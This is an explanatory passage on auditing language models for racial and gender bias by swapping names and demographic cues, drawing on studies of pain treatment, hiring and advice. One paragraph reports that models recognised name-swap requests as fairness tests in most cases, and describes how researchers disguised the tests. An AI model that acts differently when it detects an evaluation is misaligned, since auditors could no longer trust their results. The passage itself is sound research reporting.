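Young and Matthews tested 24 configurations of 17 models on cases of patients in pain, an area of concern because doctors have undertreated the pain of minority patients. They described each patient as a White, Black, Hispanic or Asian man or woman, or gave only a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with White men was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On 50 cases designed by a clinician, the largest difference in rated pain was 0.17 points on a ten-point scale.

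The results on opioids are less certain. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning switched on, offered opioids to Black patients about ten percentage points more often than to White men. That difference was significant after correcting only for the comparisons within that model. Across all the models, the data couldn't exclude differences of up to 16 percentage points in how often they offered opioids.

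Changing the patient's identity flipped answers slightly more often than re-running the same request did, by a median of 0.5 percentage points. By the formula above, a real excess of this size in yes-or-no answers would mean that identity typically shifts a patient's chances by about seven points, up or down. The excess may be noise, but its small size doesn't rule out effects on individuals.

The choice of model mattered much more than the patient's group. The same White male patients received the high opioid dose in 6% of one model's responses and 93% of another's. In an earlier study of emergency triage, Young and Matthews found that changing a patient's sex flipped between 9.9% and 43.8% of decisions, depending on the model. Given the floors Bellibatlu and colleagues measured, a figure near the lower end could be entirely noise.

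In chat, the person whose name changes is usually the user. OpenAI's *Evaluating fairness in ChatGPT* calls fairness toward the user "first-person fairness" and distinguishes it from fairness in decisions that institutions make about others. The developer gives the chatbot the same request under different user names and compares the replies. Because a reply isn't a yes-or-no decision, someone has to judge which differences matter, such as a lower suggested salary, and which are harmless, such as addressing the user by name.

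*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by asking for a yes, a no or a number. The study compared four ways of signalling a user's race (a first name, dialect, earlier conversations and an explicit statement) in 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salary and law. Names and earlier conversations produced almost no average gap between Black and White users, while dialect and explicit statements often produced one. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 favoured Black users under some cues and White users under others.

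They also measured how each cue changed a model's answers compared with no cue at all. Black and White versions of the same cue changed the answers in nearly the same way (a correlation of 0.98), while different cues for the same race changed them less similarly (0.66). Part of this difference may come from format, because names and explicit statements came in a note before the question, while dialect changed the question itself. Still, an auditor who tests only names can't conclude that race doesn't affect a model's answers.

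### How a swap can mislead

**Names suggest more than race.** Morla and colleagues found that the social class models inferred from the names in their study closely followed race. Names also suggest age, because their popularity changes over time. An auditor who finds that a name affects a model's output therefore can't attribute the effect to race alone. Even if a model strongly associates a surname with an elite university, it won't necessarily favour that surname in a later decision, as *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out.

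Using a single name to represent a group can also mislead. In one of Young and Matthews's tests, the model Gemma 3 seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than White men's. The difference was 0.13 points when compared with patients named Greg Baker, but only 0.01 when compared with those named Todd Walsh. If Greg Baker had been the only White man's name in the test, they would have mistaken an effect of that name for an effect of race or sex.

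**The edited text may not make sense.** A résumé that says "John" at the top but mentions the presidency of a women's engineering society tests how a model handles a contradiction. If the tester removes the society, she also changes a qualification. Even when the wording makes sense, it can differ in more than the attribute. Bellibatlu and colleagues revised an early design because its descriptions of patients with limited English also differed in form from the others. Their later descriptions have the same number of words.

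**A case's other details may determine the answer regardless of the attribute.** In the pain study, nine of 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time on the clinician's cases, so the test could hardly detect a preference for other patients. In a pilot that stated the patient's own pain rating, two models copied that number every time. Cases near the decision boundary are more revealing, but their results are noisier and overstate how many ordinary decisions would flip.

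**The model may recognise the test.** When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four applications that were identical except for names, the models ranked them equal every time. Asked afterwards what the request was for, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. They also ranked applications equal when only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, and usually called those requests fairness tests too. The equal rankings therefore don't show that the models have a preference or that they are trying to hide one.

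Vohra and Ravikiran disguised the test by also varying the quality of the applications and balancing that quality across groups. The models then identified it as a fairness test without prompting only 2% of the time. The figure was 70% when the question offered that answer as an option, but it was 74% for similar requests with no difference between groups, so the wording of the question had apparently suggested the answer.

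Disguise can introduce other errors. In the same study, an application's position in the list affected its rank at least as much as any group difference did. In another part, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under a reworded prompt, but the two groups had received different applications. When the applications were the same, the effect of rewording was 0.01 points.

Sometimes the answer should change when the attribute does. A doctor may order a pregnancy test for a woman with abdominal pain but not for a man. Replacing "gay" with "straight" in an insult may remove the insult, so a toxicity classifier that changes its answer could be right both times. Tonneau and colleagues therefore used only questions whose answers shouldn't depend on race or sex. Bellibatlu and colleagues instead list in advance which differences are medically defensible. This is better than deciding after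 seeing the results, when people can find a reason for almost any changed answer.

### What developers, auditors and applicants can find out

A developer is in the best position to run the test. It can fix the seed, repeat each case hundreds of times and compare versions before release. It can also change the model's internal activity. Karvonen and Marks found the patterns of activity that distinguish Black from White names and male from female names, and moved each to a neutral midpoint. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in their realistic hiring tests, including the one with college affiliations. But the developer of a general-purpose model usually doesn't know what instructions an employer will add, and those instructions can create a new gap.

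An outside auditor can test many companies' models with the same cases, and has less reason than the developer to want a good result. But she may not know exactly what she is testing, because companies can change a hosted model without notice. Bellibatlu and colleagues couldn't confirm the identity or settings of two of their six models. She also has to guess the employer's prompt, cutoff and other steps in its process unless the employer cooperates. If it does, she can run its actual system on its past applications, which is the most informative version of the test. New York City already requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, as Gao and colleagues note.

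An applicant usually sees one decision about one application. She could apply again under another name, but if the first application failed and the second succeeded, the difference could easily be due to chance. She can't repeat the experiment a hundred times, and the employer might treat the second application as fraud.

The rejected applicant needs someone to run the employer's system on her file many times under each name. Suppose this shows that she had a 20% chance of acceptance under her own name and a 40% chance under another. This is strong evidence that the system responded to her name, but it doesn't settle whether the name caused her rejection on the day. Given that she was rejected, the probability that she would have been accepted under the other name is anywhere from 25% to 50%, depending on how the random variation in the system's decisions under the two names is related.

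Applicants who sue together can avoid that question by showing a pattern across many decisions. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that the software company Workday must face class-action claims that its screening tools discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. Swapping names on applications to Workday's system would provide evidence for only part of such a case. It wouldn't reveal, for example, whether the tools reject older applicants because of the length of their work history.
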